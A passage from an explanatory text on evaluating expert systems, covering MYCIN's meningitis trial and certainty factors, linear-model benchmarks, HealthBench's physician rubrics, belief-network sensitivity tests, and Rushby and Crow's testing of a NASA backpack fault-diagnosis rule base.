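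The trial also could not reveal much about brittleness in either sense. Every patient had infectious meningitis, so the trial never tested MYCIN on a case outside MYCIN's scope. It called for one prescription per summary and did not systematically vary the facts. Yu and colleagues mention that in one case MYCIN would have treated for meningococcal infection even if a telltale rash had been absent or overlooked, but this shows robustness to only one change in one case.

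The researchers acknowledged the small number of cases, and explained that the evaluators already had to analyse ten complex cases and rate 100 prescriptions. They also pointed to tests on several hundred other cases, and called for further study in a clinic, where physicians' willingness to use the program and its effect on patients would also matter.

### How disagreement limits the score

MYCIN's score of 65% is better than it sounds for a medical adviser. The evaluators rejected nearly half of all the prescriptions they saw, and the five faculty specialists averaged only 55.5%. Three of those five would have qualified as evaluators by the trial's own criteria.

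When experts disagree, nobody can satisfy them all. On the meningococcal meningitis case, four evaluators recommended penicillin, as MYCIN did. The other four wanted chloramphenicol as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN's prescription could therefore get at most half the votes, which did not count as a majority.

The highest attainable score depends on how often such splits occur. Suppose all eight evaluators would accept the best available prescription in five cases, while in the other five no prescription could win more than five votes. The highest possible total would then be 5 × 8 + 5 × 5 = 65 ratings out of 80, or 81%, and MYCIN's 52 would be four-fifths of that. The published totals do not give the real maximum, but the trial could have measured something close to it, the score that a leading specialist gets from his peers. Every evaluator had written a recommendation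 for every case, so the team could have included these among the prescriptions to be rated and had the other seven evaluators rate each one.

Rushby therefore argued that if experts agree with each other only 70% of the time, it is inappropriate to expect a system to agree with any one of them 90% of the time. He also suggested that the people who currently do the job may be a fairer comparison than the leading experts. A system whose answers an expert accepts 75% of the time may be worth having if ordinary practitioners do worse.

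This reasoning can excuse too much. Agreement among experts limits how well a system can match them, but it doesn't measure how often they are right. In one case, most evaluators accepted the tuberculosis drugs MYCIN recommended, while two rejected them. If this was the patient who did have tuberculosis, as seems likely, two of the eight evaluators were wrong where it mattered most. A buyer who learns that experts agree 70% of the time should also ask whether the task is ready for a program.

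Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features of each and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a statistical formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. A program that reproduced the doctors' severity ratings would have scored well on agreement with experts, even though those ratings were useless for predicting survival.

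### A simple formula as the competitor

Such findings suggest also testing whether an expert system does better than simple addition. Someone lists the relevant measurements, puts them on a common scale where higher always means better, and adds them up. In a hypothetical pool of graduate school applicants, test scores average 650 with a typical spread of 100, and grades average 3.5 with a spread of 0.25. An applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 is 1.0 units above average on the test and 0.8 below on grades, for a total of 0.2. An applicant with 680 and 3.7 scores 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and ranks higher.

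The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* how well such formulas had done in comparisons he and Corrigan compiled. In one, 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

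| Method of prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Human judges, on average | 0.37 |
| Formulas imitating each judge, on average | 0.43 |
| Formulas with random weights, on average | 0.51 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Best-fit formula, tested on students not used to fit it | 0.57 |
| Best-fit formula, tested on the students used to fit it | 0.69 |

The figure of 0.69 is inflated because the weights were tuned to the same grades they then predicted. On new students, the fitted formula did slightly worse than equal weights. Dawes estimated that fitted weights are worth using only with 15 or 20 observations per measurement, and here there were nine.

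Dawes had argued that a formula imitating a judge beats the judge because it keeps the judge's sound principles and leaves out fatigue, boredom and headaches. To test this, he had an assistant generate 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each measurement counted for or against. Surprisingly, these did on average at least about as well as the formulas modeled on experts' judgments. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote that his earlier explanation was wrong.

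The exact weights matter little because formulas whose weights have the same signs give similar results. Take two uncorrelated measurements, X and Y, each with a standard deviation of 1. The formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y give double weight to different measurements, yet their results have a correlation of (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. If X and Y are positively correlated, the correlation between the results is higher.

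Rushby called the judges in this comparison experts and took them to be predicting grades at Oregon, but they were students, which makes their defeat less impressive. Dawes also cites a study, however, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better.

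Rushby proposed that an expert system should at least outperform a linear formula, since there is little point in maintaining hundreds of rules that do no better than a sum. He knew of only one direct comparison, a study of hailstorm forecasts by Moninger and colleagues. They fitted a formula to each of seven forecasters' judgements on 75 cases. On those cases, six of the seven formulas predicted hail severity better than an expert system built for the task. On a larger set of 453 cases, the expert system had the highest skill score at 0.38, compared with 0.36 for a formula fitted to the actual outcomes and 0.32 to 0.34 for the others. The sampling error on each of these scores is about 0.04, so the expert system's lead over the best formula may be due to chance, though a proper test would compare the two storm by storm.

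In the abstract of a later article on the experiment, Stewart, Moninger and colleagues report that a weighted sum matched the meteorologists' forecasts more closely than the expert system did, which is awkward for anyone who builds a system to reason like an expert. Hammond and Lusk (1991) reproduce the abstract in *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*. The experiment gave all the forecasters the same prepared information, so it did not test the skill of reading a radar screen. Dawes's comparisons have the same restriction. He argued that people are good at knowing what to look for, which a formula cannot do for them, but poor at combining what they find.

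A formula that adds up measurements would have done poorly on most of MYCIN's task. Such formulas work best when each measurement affects a single outcome in the same direction, whatever the other measurements are. MYCIN had to choose a combination of drugs, and a penicillin allergy rules out penicillin however strongly the other facts favour it. A formula could have competed on a narrower question, such as how likely a bacterial infection was.

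Rushby also thought a formula could reduce the experts' workload. Testers would run both the system and the formula on many cases, accept most of the matching answers, and send the disagreements to a human. This focuses the experts on the informative cases but misses errors that the system and the formula share. Rushby suggested checking a random sample of the matching answers, which would at least show how common those shared errors are.

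### Rubrics written by physicians

Developers of medical language models now need more expert judgement than MYCIN's panel could have supplied, because the models answer in free prose and developers want to score thousands of answers every time they change a model. For its HealthBench test, released in 2025, OpenAI had 262 physicians write scoring rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health. Each rubric lists criteria with point values. One criterion might award points for telling the user to seek emergency care, and another might deduct points for recommending a dangerous dose.

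A second language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric offers 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking about allergies, and deducts 8 for a wrong dose. An answer that advises emergency care, doesn't ask about allergies and gets the dose wrong earns (10 − 8)/15, or 13%. Unlike the MYCIN panel's three categories, this scale lets a physician weight a dangerous error more heavily than an omission. But points for good advice can still offset a dangerous error, so a high average score doesn't guarantee that dangerous errors are rare.

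OpenAI again used physicians as the standard for checking its automated grader, GPT-4.1. The physicians judged whether answers met a small set of criteria that applied to many conversations, and OpenAI compared each physician's verdicts, and GPT-4.1's, with those of the other physicians. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven subject areas. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more physician on the panel, but its agreement with the others proves no more than a physician's would. The check also covered only the shared criteria, whereas most of HealthBench's roughly 48,000 criteria each apply to only one conversation.

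Writing the rubrics beforehand follows Rushby's advice to set the standard before scoring the system. But any mistake the physicians make stays in the rubric until someone revises it, lowering the score of every model that gives the right answer. A MYCIN evaluator who wrongly rejected a tuberculosis drug affected only one trial.

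## MYCIN's certainty factors: when a small change removes a diagnosis

The blinded trial compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those of physicians, but it did not test how much the advice depended on the exact numbers in the program's rules. Most rules had a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, usually based on an expert's judgement. The developers found that one opposing rule could cancel a diagnosis that many others supported, and that a difference of 0.01 in the opposing rule's number could then determine whether the diagnosis was kept. But when they later rounded all the numbers coarsely, the treatment seldom changed.

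### How MYCIN added up evidence

The numbers, called certainty factors, ranged from −1 for a conclusion the evidence ruled out to 1 for one it established. One rule gave a factor of 0.8 to the conclusion that an organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, if it was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow in air. The conditions also had certainty factors. If these were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, MYCIN multiplied the lowest by the rule's factor, giving the conclusion a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

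For each conclusion MYCIN kept a measure of belief, MB, from the rules in favour and a measure of disbelief, MD, from the rules against. It combined two favourable rules by the formula

MB = MB₁ + MB₂(1 − MB₁),

so each new piece of evidence closed part of the remaining distance to 1. Two rules worth 0.6 each give 0.84, three give 0.936, and eight give 0.9993. MD grew in the same way, and the certainty factor of the conclusion was MB − MD.

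MYCIN treated a conclusion as known only if its certainty factor exceeded 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the MYCIN experiments, explains that this threshold was meant to save effort and had no basis in the theory. Without it, MYCIN would have questioned the physician at length about possibilities with almost no support. Ignoring them made little difference, since a rule whose weakest condition has a certainty of 0.2 can add no more than 0.2 to its conclusion.

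### Eight rules against one

Suppose eight or nine rules, with factors between 0.4 and 0.8, all support the same organism and raise MB to about 0.999. Then one opposing rule applies. If its factor is 0.79, the organism's certainty factor is 0.999 − 0.79 = 0.209, and the organism stays in the diagnosis. If its factor is 0.80, the result is 0.199 and MYCIN drops the organism. This could change other conclusions, because rules that required a known organism would stop applying, and rules that required an unknown one would start to apply at full strength.

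The developers used the 0.80 case to explain why they changed the formula. They considered the behaviour counterintuitive and reported that it occasionally led MYCIN to wrong inferences. The threshold allowed a small difference to remove the diagnosis, but the subtraction was the larger problem because it had already brought such a well-supported diagnosis close to 0.2. MB cannot exceed 1, so the ninth supporting rule adds almost nothing, while the first opposing rule counts in full.

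Bill van Melle, a member of the group, redefined the certainty factor as

CF = (MB − MD) / (1 − min(MB, MD)).

In the example, the new formula gives 0.209/0.21 for an opposing rule with a strength of 0.79 and 0.199/0.20 for one with a strength of 0.80. Both come to about 0.995, so MYCIN keeps the diagnosis either way. The developers adopted the formula in about 1977. It also let MYCIN store one number per conclusion instead of two.

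Probability theory helps explain why the new formula behaves better. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. The article redefined the factors in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Under one such definition, a positive factor x multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 1/(1 − x), and a negative factor of the same size divides them by that amount. The supporting rules in the example multiply the odds by 1,000, and the opposing rule of 0.80 divides them by 5. Together they multiply the odds by 200, which corresponds to a factor of 1 − 1/200, or 0.995.

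PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration that SRI developed at about the same time, used likelihood ratios directly. These ratios have no upper limit, so further supporting evidence kept its weight.

Under the revised formula, a small change in the evidence could still remove a diagnosis, but at a different point. With MB at 0.6, an opposing total of 0.49 gives a certainty factor of 0.216, while one of 0.50 gives exactly 0.2, which is too low to count. The evidence for and against is of similar strength in this case, and a physician might well hesitate. Any program that turns degrees of belief into a decision about whether to treat has to switch at some point, but the old formula could switch even when the evidence was overwhelmingly on one side.

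### Rounding every number in the rules

MYCIN performed well even before the revision, which made its developers wonder how much the exact factors mattered. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this with a sensitivity analysis on the ten meningitis cases from the blinded trial. For each run they rounded every rule's factor to a coarser scale, then compared MYCIN's list of likely organisms and choice of drugs with the originals.

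With five intervals, for instance, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The table shows the results and what 0.2 and 0.8, the two most common values apart from certainty, round to.

| Intervals in the scale | 0.2 becomes | 0.8 becomes | Cases with a different organism list, out of 10 | Cases with different therapy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
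| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Even with certainty factors limited to 0, 0.5 and 1, MYCIN prescribed the same drugs in seven of the ten cases. The developers concluded that the rules were not finely tuned and did not need to be, which makes it easier to get such numbers from experts.

The two finest scales were a mild test, however, because they left the two most common values unchanged. The developers also wrote that the factors could be modified by 0.2 in either direction, which goes somewhat beyond their results. The five-interval scale moves factors by at most 0.1. The four-interval scale moves them by at most 0.125, yet it changed the therapy in one case. Only the two-interval scale moves any factor by as much as 0.2, and it changed the therapy in three cases.

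Ten cases are also too few to rule out occasional changes in therapy. Clancey and Cooper ran the cases with the revised formula, so their results are not evidence that the old one was reliable.

Unlike the blinded trial, the experiment needed no panel of specialists, because a computer could compare the new advice with MYCIN's original advice. But it did not show whether the changed prescriptions were worse than the originals or equally good.

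### Why most changes had no effect

The 0.199 example and the 1979 results are compatible, because a threshold matters only when a number is close to it. Clancey's analysis of the rules suggested that such close values would be uncommon. Chains of inference were short and the conditions often held with certainty, so MYCIN seldom multiplied several uncertain values. Many conclusions also depended on a single rule, whose factor could fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and still be far above 0.2. Where many rules supported the same conclusion, changing one had little effect. If eight rules each contribute 0.6 and one of them drops to 0.4, MB falls from 0.9993 to 0.9990.

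Many of the remaining changes did not affect which drugs MYCIN prescribed. MYCIN ranked the possible organisms by certainty factor and cut the list at the largest gap. Suppose three organisms score 0.80, 0.55 and 0.31. The largest gap is between the first and the second, so MYCIN treats only the first. If the second organism's score rises to 0.56, the largest gap is now below it, and MYCIN treats both. The difference of 0.01 changes the list, but the prescription stays the same if the drug for the first organism also kills the second.

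In the three-interval run, five lists of organisms changed but only one prescription did. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, adds that MYCIN covered 120 organisms, but one patient would rarely need treatment for more than half a dozen. Errors in the list could therefore have no effect on the prescription, because MYCIN used the list to choose among a small number of drugs. The same errors would have mattered more in a program that had to name the one correct organism.

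The developers had already argued about robustness in 1976, in messages they later reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Clancey wrote that changing a factor by up to 0.2 did not affect which rules applied, as long as the numbers stayed above 0.2. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, replied that this was certainly not true of his. His rules divided the evidence into many small pieces, with factors such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, that had to add up before a conclusion counted.

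Rules like Yu's can leave a conclusion close to the threshold. Two rules worth 0.10 each combine to give 0.19, just below the threshold, so MYCIN ignores the conclusion. If the expert had set one of them one step higher, at 0.15, the total would be 0.235 and the conclusion would count. Clancey doubted that anyone had a reliable sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.10. The 1979 experiment later suggested that such effects seldom changed the prescription, at least in the ten cases.

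### Stable numbers in the wrong rules

An answer can also survive every change in the numbers and still be wrong. In a memo of March 1976, Clancey illustrated this with three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

- A forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain, with a factor of 0.1.
- Summer counts against rain, with a factor of −0.9.
- Many clouds support rain, with a factor of 0.1.

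Each rule seems reasonable alone. On a cloudy summer day with a forecast of rain, the original formula gives 0.19 − 0.9 = −0.71, which is strong evidence against rain. Clancey's judgement was 0.5 in favour, because both clouds and such a forecast are much stronger evidence of rain in summer, when he expected neither.

MYCIN's arithmetic assumed that each rule's evidence had the same weight regardless of the other rules' results. The umbrella rules violate this assumption, and the revised formula, which gives −0.88, doesn't help. Better numbers wouldn't help either, since moving all three factors by 0.2 in favour of rain still gives −0.39. These rules would look reassuringly stable in a sensitivity analysis, because every result is against taking the umbrella. As a remedy, Clancey proposed writing new rules for the combinations, so that an expert would have to consider clouds and summer together.

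### Belief networks with deliberately wrong probabilities

Researchers later began to favor belief networks over certainty factors. A belief network is a diagram that links diseases and findings and gives the links probabilities. A program uses it to calculate how probable each disease is, given the known findings. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe argued that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors because the networks have a firm basis in probability theory. Critics objected that networks need a great many probabilities, which nobody can supply precisely.

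Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, summarise a much larger test of this objection than MYCIN's, which they first published in 1996. They took three networks for liver and bile diseases from an existing medical knowledge base. The smallest had two diseases and 42 nodes, and the largest had four diseases and 245 nodes. The researchers then added random errors to one kind of probability at a time:

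- links, the chance that a disease produces a particular finding;
- leaks, the chance that the finding appears without any of the listed causes;
- priors, the chance that a patient has the disease before any findings are known.

The team added the errors to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. At the lowest of the three noise settings, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by 10, turning 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. At the two higher settings, the typical factors were 100 and 1,000. The team made ten noisy versions for each combination of network, noise level and kind of probability. Including the three originals, they had 273 networks, which they ran a total of 291,200 times.

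There were too few real patients to test the networks, so the team generated artificial ones from the full knowledge base. The team therefore knew which diseases each patient had, and could score a network by the average probability it assigned to the correct answer. Scores fell as the noise increased, but surprisingly little given the size of the errors. Noise in the links did the most harm, mainly by lowering the probability of diseases that were present. Noise in the leaks mainly produced false alarms. Performance under leak and prior noise dropped sharply at the highest noise level.

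One reason for the robustness is that, with plenty of evidence, the correct probability is often near 0 or 1 and errors hardly move it. Another lies in the scoring. Henrion and colleagues compare two imaginary systems facing patients who have a 70% chance of a disease. System A always gives 0.7. System B gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, at random. The average probability that A assigns to the truth is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and B's is the same because its estimates also average 0.7. (The paper prints 0.56, an arithmetical slip.)

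The two systems would lead physicians to treat patients very differently. Of 100 such patients, 70 have the disease. If physicians treat anyone whose stated probability is above 0.5, all 70 receive treatment with A, but about 35 of them go untreated with B. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, does distinguish the systems. A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.30, where lower is better. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can reward a noisy network for disagreeing with a noise-free one.

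They also argue that if errors in the probabilities do not harm the diagnosis, those errors should not harm the decision based on it. The example of A and B shows that good average results do not guarantee this. The inference is safer when most patients are far from the treatment threshold, as they tend to be after extensive tests. With all the findings available, the original networks assigned the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.978. With only the symptoms a patient would volunteer at the start, the three-disease network averaged 0.22. Physicians treating suspected meningitis have to decide before much of the evidence is available, when a patient is more likely to be near the threshold.

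The experiment therefore extends MYCIN's result to another method and many more cases. However, the errors were random, so they could cancel out, unlike an expert's consistent overestimates. The findings also concern diagnosis, and Henrion and colleagues expected that networks used for prediction might be more sensitive. They concluded that builders should put more effort into identifying the right diseases, findings and relationships than into refining the numbers, a conclusion that Clancey's umbrella rules also support.

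### When similar patients need different treatment

Clancey and Cooper, like Henrion and colleagues, changed the numbers inside the program and kept the patient cases the same. This makes a jump in the output fairly easy to interpret. The best treatment for each patient stays the same, so if two versions of the program prescribe different drugs, at least one has missed the best choice, unless the two prescriptions are equally good.

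Testers can also keep the program fixed and alter the patient's details, which is closer to what happens in use. A sudden change in the output is then harder to interpret, because sensitivity analysis assumes that similar cases should get similar answers, and in medicine they sometimes should not. MYCIN gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, when a patient had burns. It raised the weight again if it was already considering *Pseudomonas* and the patient had a particular kind of skin lesion. Two patients whose records differ in one entry out of dozens might therefore correctly receive different drugs, and a program that gave both the same prescription would be more dangerous even though it looked more stable.

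Testers therefore need someone who knows which details should matter. Anyone can say that changing the patient's record number should not change the prescription, but it takes a specialist to say whether a skin lesion should, and specialists may disagree, as they did in the blinded trial. Sensitivity analysis can still save specialists much of their time by picking out the few changes that alter the treatment. But testers also need to ask a specialist about the changes that did not alter it, to find cases where the treatment should have changed.

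## The astronaut backpack's fault-diagnosis rules: order effects and unhandled inputs

In the late 1980s, the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas built NASA a prototype rule-based program for diagnosing faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside the Space Shuttle. Testers could look up the program's correct outputs in a table, whereas anyone testing MYCIN needed a specialist to say whether a change in a patient's record should change the prescription.

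In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) used the prototype to try out Rushby's proposals for testing AI software. Because they had a precise standard of correctness, they could run thousands of tests automatically. They found that the program went into an endless loop when the astronaut gave no command, and that it reported the controls as sound without checking them when two commands arrived together. It also diagnosed faults correctly only because its rules happened to be listed in a particular order.

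### The backpack and its 104 rules

The backpack had two sides, A and B, each with its own electronics, gas supply and 12 thrusters. The astronaut used hand controls to move and turn, and gyroscopes could also issue commands to hold the astronaut steady. The electronics turned these commands into signals that opened the thruster valves. Both sides normally worked together, in primary mode. If one failed, the other could fly the backpack alone, in backup mode. If both failed, the Shuttle had to rescue the astronaut. On the real backpack, the astronaut diagnosed faults, which limited how NASA could use it.

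The prototype modelled a simplified backpack. For each command, a table listed the thrusters that should fire. For instance, a command to tilt in the positive direction should switch on two thrusters on side A and none on side B. If the thrusters that were on differed from the table, the electronics on that side were faulty. The program then tested both sides in backup mode, starting with the suspect one. If only one side worked, the program chose it. If both worked, it chose the side that had not been suspect. If neither worked, it called for help.

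Of the 104 rules, 73 encoded the table of correct thrusters, 14 handled recovery, 7 tested the tanks and thrusters, and 10 dealt with printing and demonstrations. The rule for the tilt command, slightly simplified, read:

- If both sides are on, the only command is a positive tilt, and either of the two thrusters is off or any other thruster on side A is on, record a failure and mark side A as suspect.

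None of this involved an expert's judgement or certainty factors.

### How the interpreter chooses a rule

McDonnell Douglas wrote the rules in CLIPS, a language developed at NASA. A CLIPS program keeps facts in working memory. As in R1, the interpreter fires one matching rule on each cycle, and that rule can add or delete facts. The program stops when no rule matches.

When several rules match, the interpreter applies a conflict resolution procedure. Programmers can give a rule a priority number, called its salience, and rules with higher salience generally fire first. Among rules of equal salience, newly triggered rules fire before those already waiting. A rule that has fired does not fire again until its conditions change, which prevents one kind of endless loop. Unlike R1's interpreter, the CLIPS interpreter apparently did not favor special cases over general rules.

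A preference for recent facts was also what made the engine adviser's advice depend on the order of entry. In the following invented example, each rule also deletes a fact that the other needs:

- If the fault is undiagnosed and the pressure is low, delete "undiagnosed" and report a leak.
- If the fault is undiagnosed and the temperature is high, delete "undiagnosed" and report a cooling failure.

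Suppose an operator enters "undiagnosed", then the low pressure, then the high temperature, and starts the program. Both rules match, but the temperature was entered last, so the rule it triggered fires first. That rule reports a cooling failure and deletes "undiagnosed", which prevents the leak rule from firing. If the operator enters the same two readings in the other order, the program reports a leak.

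Giving one rule a higher salience would make the order of entry irrelevant, but someone would have to decide which diagnosis should take precedence when both readings are abnormal, or write a third rule for that case. The two original rules don't specify a precedence, so the interpreter uses the order of entry, which has nothing to do with the fault.

Rushby had hoped that an existing mathematical test could detect such rule sets automatically. A set of rules is confluent if the final result is the same whichever matching rule fires first. The standard test looks for pairs of rules that compete for the same facts and checks whether their results eventually lead to the same place. Rushby and Crow showed that this fails for rules like the following, where each rule replaces the fact on the left with the one on the right:

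- A becomes B.
- A becomes C.
- B becomes D.
- C becomes D, unless E is present.

Only the first two rules compete, and both B and C can lead to D, so the rules pass the test. But if the program starts with A and E, the route through B ends in D, while the route through C stops at C. Salience causes the same problem. Both features are common in CLIPS programs, so the test is not reliable for such programs.

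A more modest approach is to prove only properties that hold regardless of how the interpreter chooses. *Formal verification of AI software* (Rushby and Whitehurst, 1989) introduced this idea as approximate semantics. A property always holds if it is true at the start and no rule can make it false. In the leak example, working memory always contains exactly one of "undiagnosed", "leak" and "cooling failure", because each rule replaces "undiagnosed" with one of the other two. This proves that the program never gives two diagnoses, but not which diagnosis it gives.

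### A test that leaves no trace

Rushby and Crow tried to use this approach to show that the backpack program carried out its tests in the right sequence. They failed because they could not reconcile the program's behaviour with its rules. One recovery rule seemed to lead directly, without a test, to another that marked the suspect side as fault-free, yet the program usually detected faults on that side.

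They worked out the reason by experimenting with the interpreter. Suppose side A has failed in primary mode. A recovery rule deletes the record of that failure and switches off side B, so that side A runs alone in backup mode. Working memory now contains no failure, so a rule that declares side A sound already matches. If side A is also faulty in backup mode, a rule from the thruster table matches too. When the table rule fires first, it records a new failure, and the rule declaring side A sound no longer matches. A side passes the test if no table rule fires, so a passed test leaves no trace in the program's record of what it did.

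The result therefore depended on which of the two rules fired first. They had equal salience and the same facts triggered both, and the CLIPS documentation does not guarantee any order in that case. The version of CLIPS that Rushby and Crow used generally fired the rule that appeared earlier in the file, and the table rules came before the recovery rules. When Rushby and Crow put the recovery rules first, the program suspected side A but never tested it in backup mode, and declared it sound although it was faulty.

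The order of the facts also mattered. If the facts about side A came before those about side B, the program tested side B first. This seems less harmful, because if both sides failed in primary mode but worked in backup mode, the order would determine which side the program left on, and either would do.

Even thousands of tests could not have revealed the program's dependence on rule order if they all used the same file and the same version of CLIPS. A new version of CLIPS might have broken the program even if no one had changed a rule. Rushby and Crow did not think the developers had been unreasonable, since everything the developers saw the interpreter do would have confirmed their assumption about rule order. The developers already used eight levels of salience, enough to trigger a warning from CLIPS's own checking tool, and would have needed more to control the order properly.

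Rushby had earlier proposed that interpreters offer a test mode that explores every possible sequence of rules. Failing that, he suggested that testers repeat each case under every available conflict resolution strategy. After studying the backpack program, he and Crow suggested a mode that puts rules of equal salience in random order. If two rules compete and one order gives the wrong answer, each run has an even chance of exposing the fault, and ten runs would expose it 99.9% of the time.

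### Eleven classes of input

For the functional tests, which compare a program's behaviour with what it is supposed to do, Rushby and Crow adapted a method by Weyuker and Ostrand. They put inputs in the same class if the inputs followed the same route through the program and its documentation treated them alike. If the grouping is right, one test per class is enough. Rushby and Crow tested seven of the 11 resulting classes exhaustively, using automatically generated combinations of thrusters, and ran two to five cases in each of the other four.

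The table combines classes that differ only in which side the program tested first.

| Command and state of the electronics | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 1 | Endless loop |
| Two or more commands at once | 1 | Both sides reported as sound without a test |
| One command, both sides sound in primary mode | 1 | Correct |
| Fault in primary mode, both sides sound in backup | 2 | Correct |
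| Fault in primary mode, both sides faulty in backup | 2 | Correct |
| Fault in primary mode, suspect side faulty in backup, other side sound | 2 | Correct |
| Fault in primary mode, suspect side sound in backup, other side faulty | 2 | Wrong failure report first, then correct recovery |

The program misbehaved in four of the 11 classes, though in two of them it still chose the right side. The endless loop is serious because it kept the program from reporting a clear fault, a thruster firing when the astronaut had given no command.

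The program's documentation assumed that only one command would arrive at a time, but no rule checked this. When two commands arrived together, none of the table rules matched, and the program treated this as a pass. In one test, the astronaut commanded a downward movement and a rotation at the same time. Side A fired only one of its two thrusters for the downward movement, and none of the thrusters for the rotation fired. The program reported that both sides were on and that the test case was complete.

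This is an out-of-scope failure because the builders had not planned for the input, but the input was hardly unusual. The real backpack's electronics accepted simultaneous movement and rotation commands and had rules for contradictory ones. The developers could have added a simple check to reject multiple commands, just as a programmer can reject a temperature below absolute zero.

The case also exposed a gap in the requirements. Rushby and Crow had to reconstruct part of the specification from the code. Under their version, if there is more than one command, the program should declare the electronics sound without examining the thrusters. The program met this requirement, but they still listed its behaviour as an error because critical faults would go undetected.

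They also questioned the recovery procedure itself. When a side failed in primary mode, the program always tested that same side first in backup mode, though on the real backpack it would almost certainly be faulty there too. The test would have exposed an astronaut to misfiring thrusters. Switching to the other side, and trying the suspect one only if that failed, would have been safer. Testing the code against the intended procedure cannot find this kind of mistake.

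Rushby and Crow didn't design the functional tests to catch errors in the thruster table because they could find those by reading the rules. Four rules for gyroscope commands to roll in the positive direction turned out to require the automatic steadying system to be off, whereas all the other gyroscope rules required it to be on. With the system on, no rule would have checked the thrusters for that command, and the program would presumably have passed them. One test per class could easily have missed this, since a test with a tilt command does not exercise the rules for rolling.

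Structural tests, which aim to exercise every part of the code, were harder to design because rules have no explicit paths. A simple approach is to draw a diagram with an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first adds a fact that the second needs. But the same few facts about which side was on or suspect occurred throughout the backpack program, so the diagram would have connected almost all the rules. This approach also produces false connections. If one rule adds X and Z, and another needs X but requires Z to be absent, the diagram connects them even though the first rule blocks the second.

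Rushby and Crow drew an arrow between two rules only if the rules agreed on every fact they shared and their conditions did not contradict each other. For the recovery rules on side A, the diagram contained four routes that the program could take, which matched the ones the functional analysis had predicted, and eight that it could not. Two of the impossible routes arose because the programmers had used separate facts for "side A is good" and "side A has failed" instead of one fact and its negation. A few added constraints, such as that only one side can be suspect at a time, would remove the rest. The method gives testers a definite list of sequences to cover, but someone who understands the program still has to remove the impossible ones.

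### Checking rules without running them

Testers can also look for suspicious patterns in the text of the rules. Preece writes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that the first tool to do this for an expert system was probably one that Stanford researchers built in 1982 for ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment. The tool grouped the rules by the item they drew a conclusion about and made a table of every combination of conditions. If a conclusion depends on two yes-or-no conditions, the table has four rows, and an empty row suggests a missing rule.

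Later tools looked for four main kinds of anomaly:

- **Redundancy:** a rule adds nothing. If professors have doctorates and people with doctorates are graduates, a rule that professors are graduates is unnecessary.
- **Conflict:** a legitimate input leads to incompatible conclusions, as when one rule derives q from p and another derives not-q from p.
- **Circularity:** a chain of rules leads back to its own starting point.
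- **Deficiency:** a legitimate input produces no conclusion when it should.

CHECK, which the aerospace company Lockheed developed in the mid-1980s, extended the ONCOCIN checks to cover circular chains, conclusions that nothing used and conditions that nothing could satisfy. Its successor, EVA, let users add background knowledge. EVA could recognise "male" and "not male" as contradictory on its own, and if a user declared "male" and "pregnant" incompatible, it could also find inputs from which the rules would derive both. Any anomaly is only a reason to look more closely, since a programmer may have intended it.

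The early tools compared rules in pairs. Rushby used an example like this one to show what they missed:

- P or Q gives A.
- Q or R gives B.
- A gives D.
- B gives not-D.

If Q is true, the first two of these rules give A and B, and the other two then give D and not-D. Comparing the rules in pairs doesn't reveal this contradiction, because no two of them have the same conditions and opposite conclusions.

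To find the contradiction, a checker has to trace each conclusion back to the inputs. D follows from "P or Q", and not-D follows from "Q or R". Both conditions hold whenever Q is true, and also when P and R are true without Q, so the rules contradict each other in five of the eight possible combinations of inputs. A person still has to determine which of those five can actually occur. If P, Q and R are mutually exclusive readings of one dial, the contradiction can occur only when the dial reads Q.

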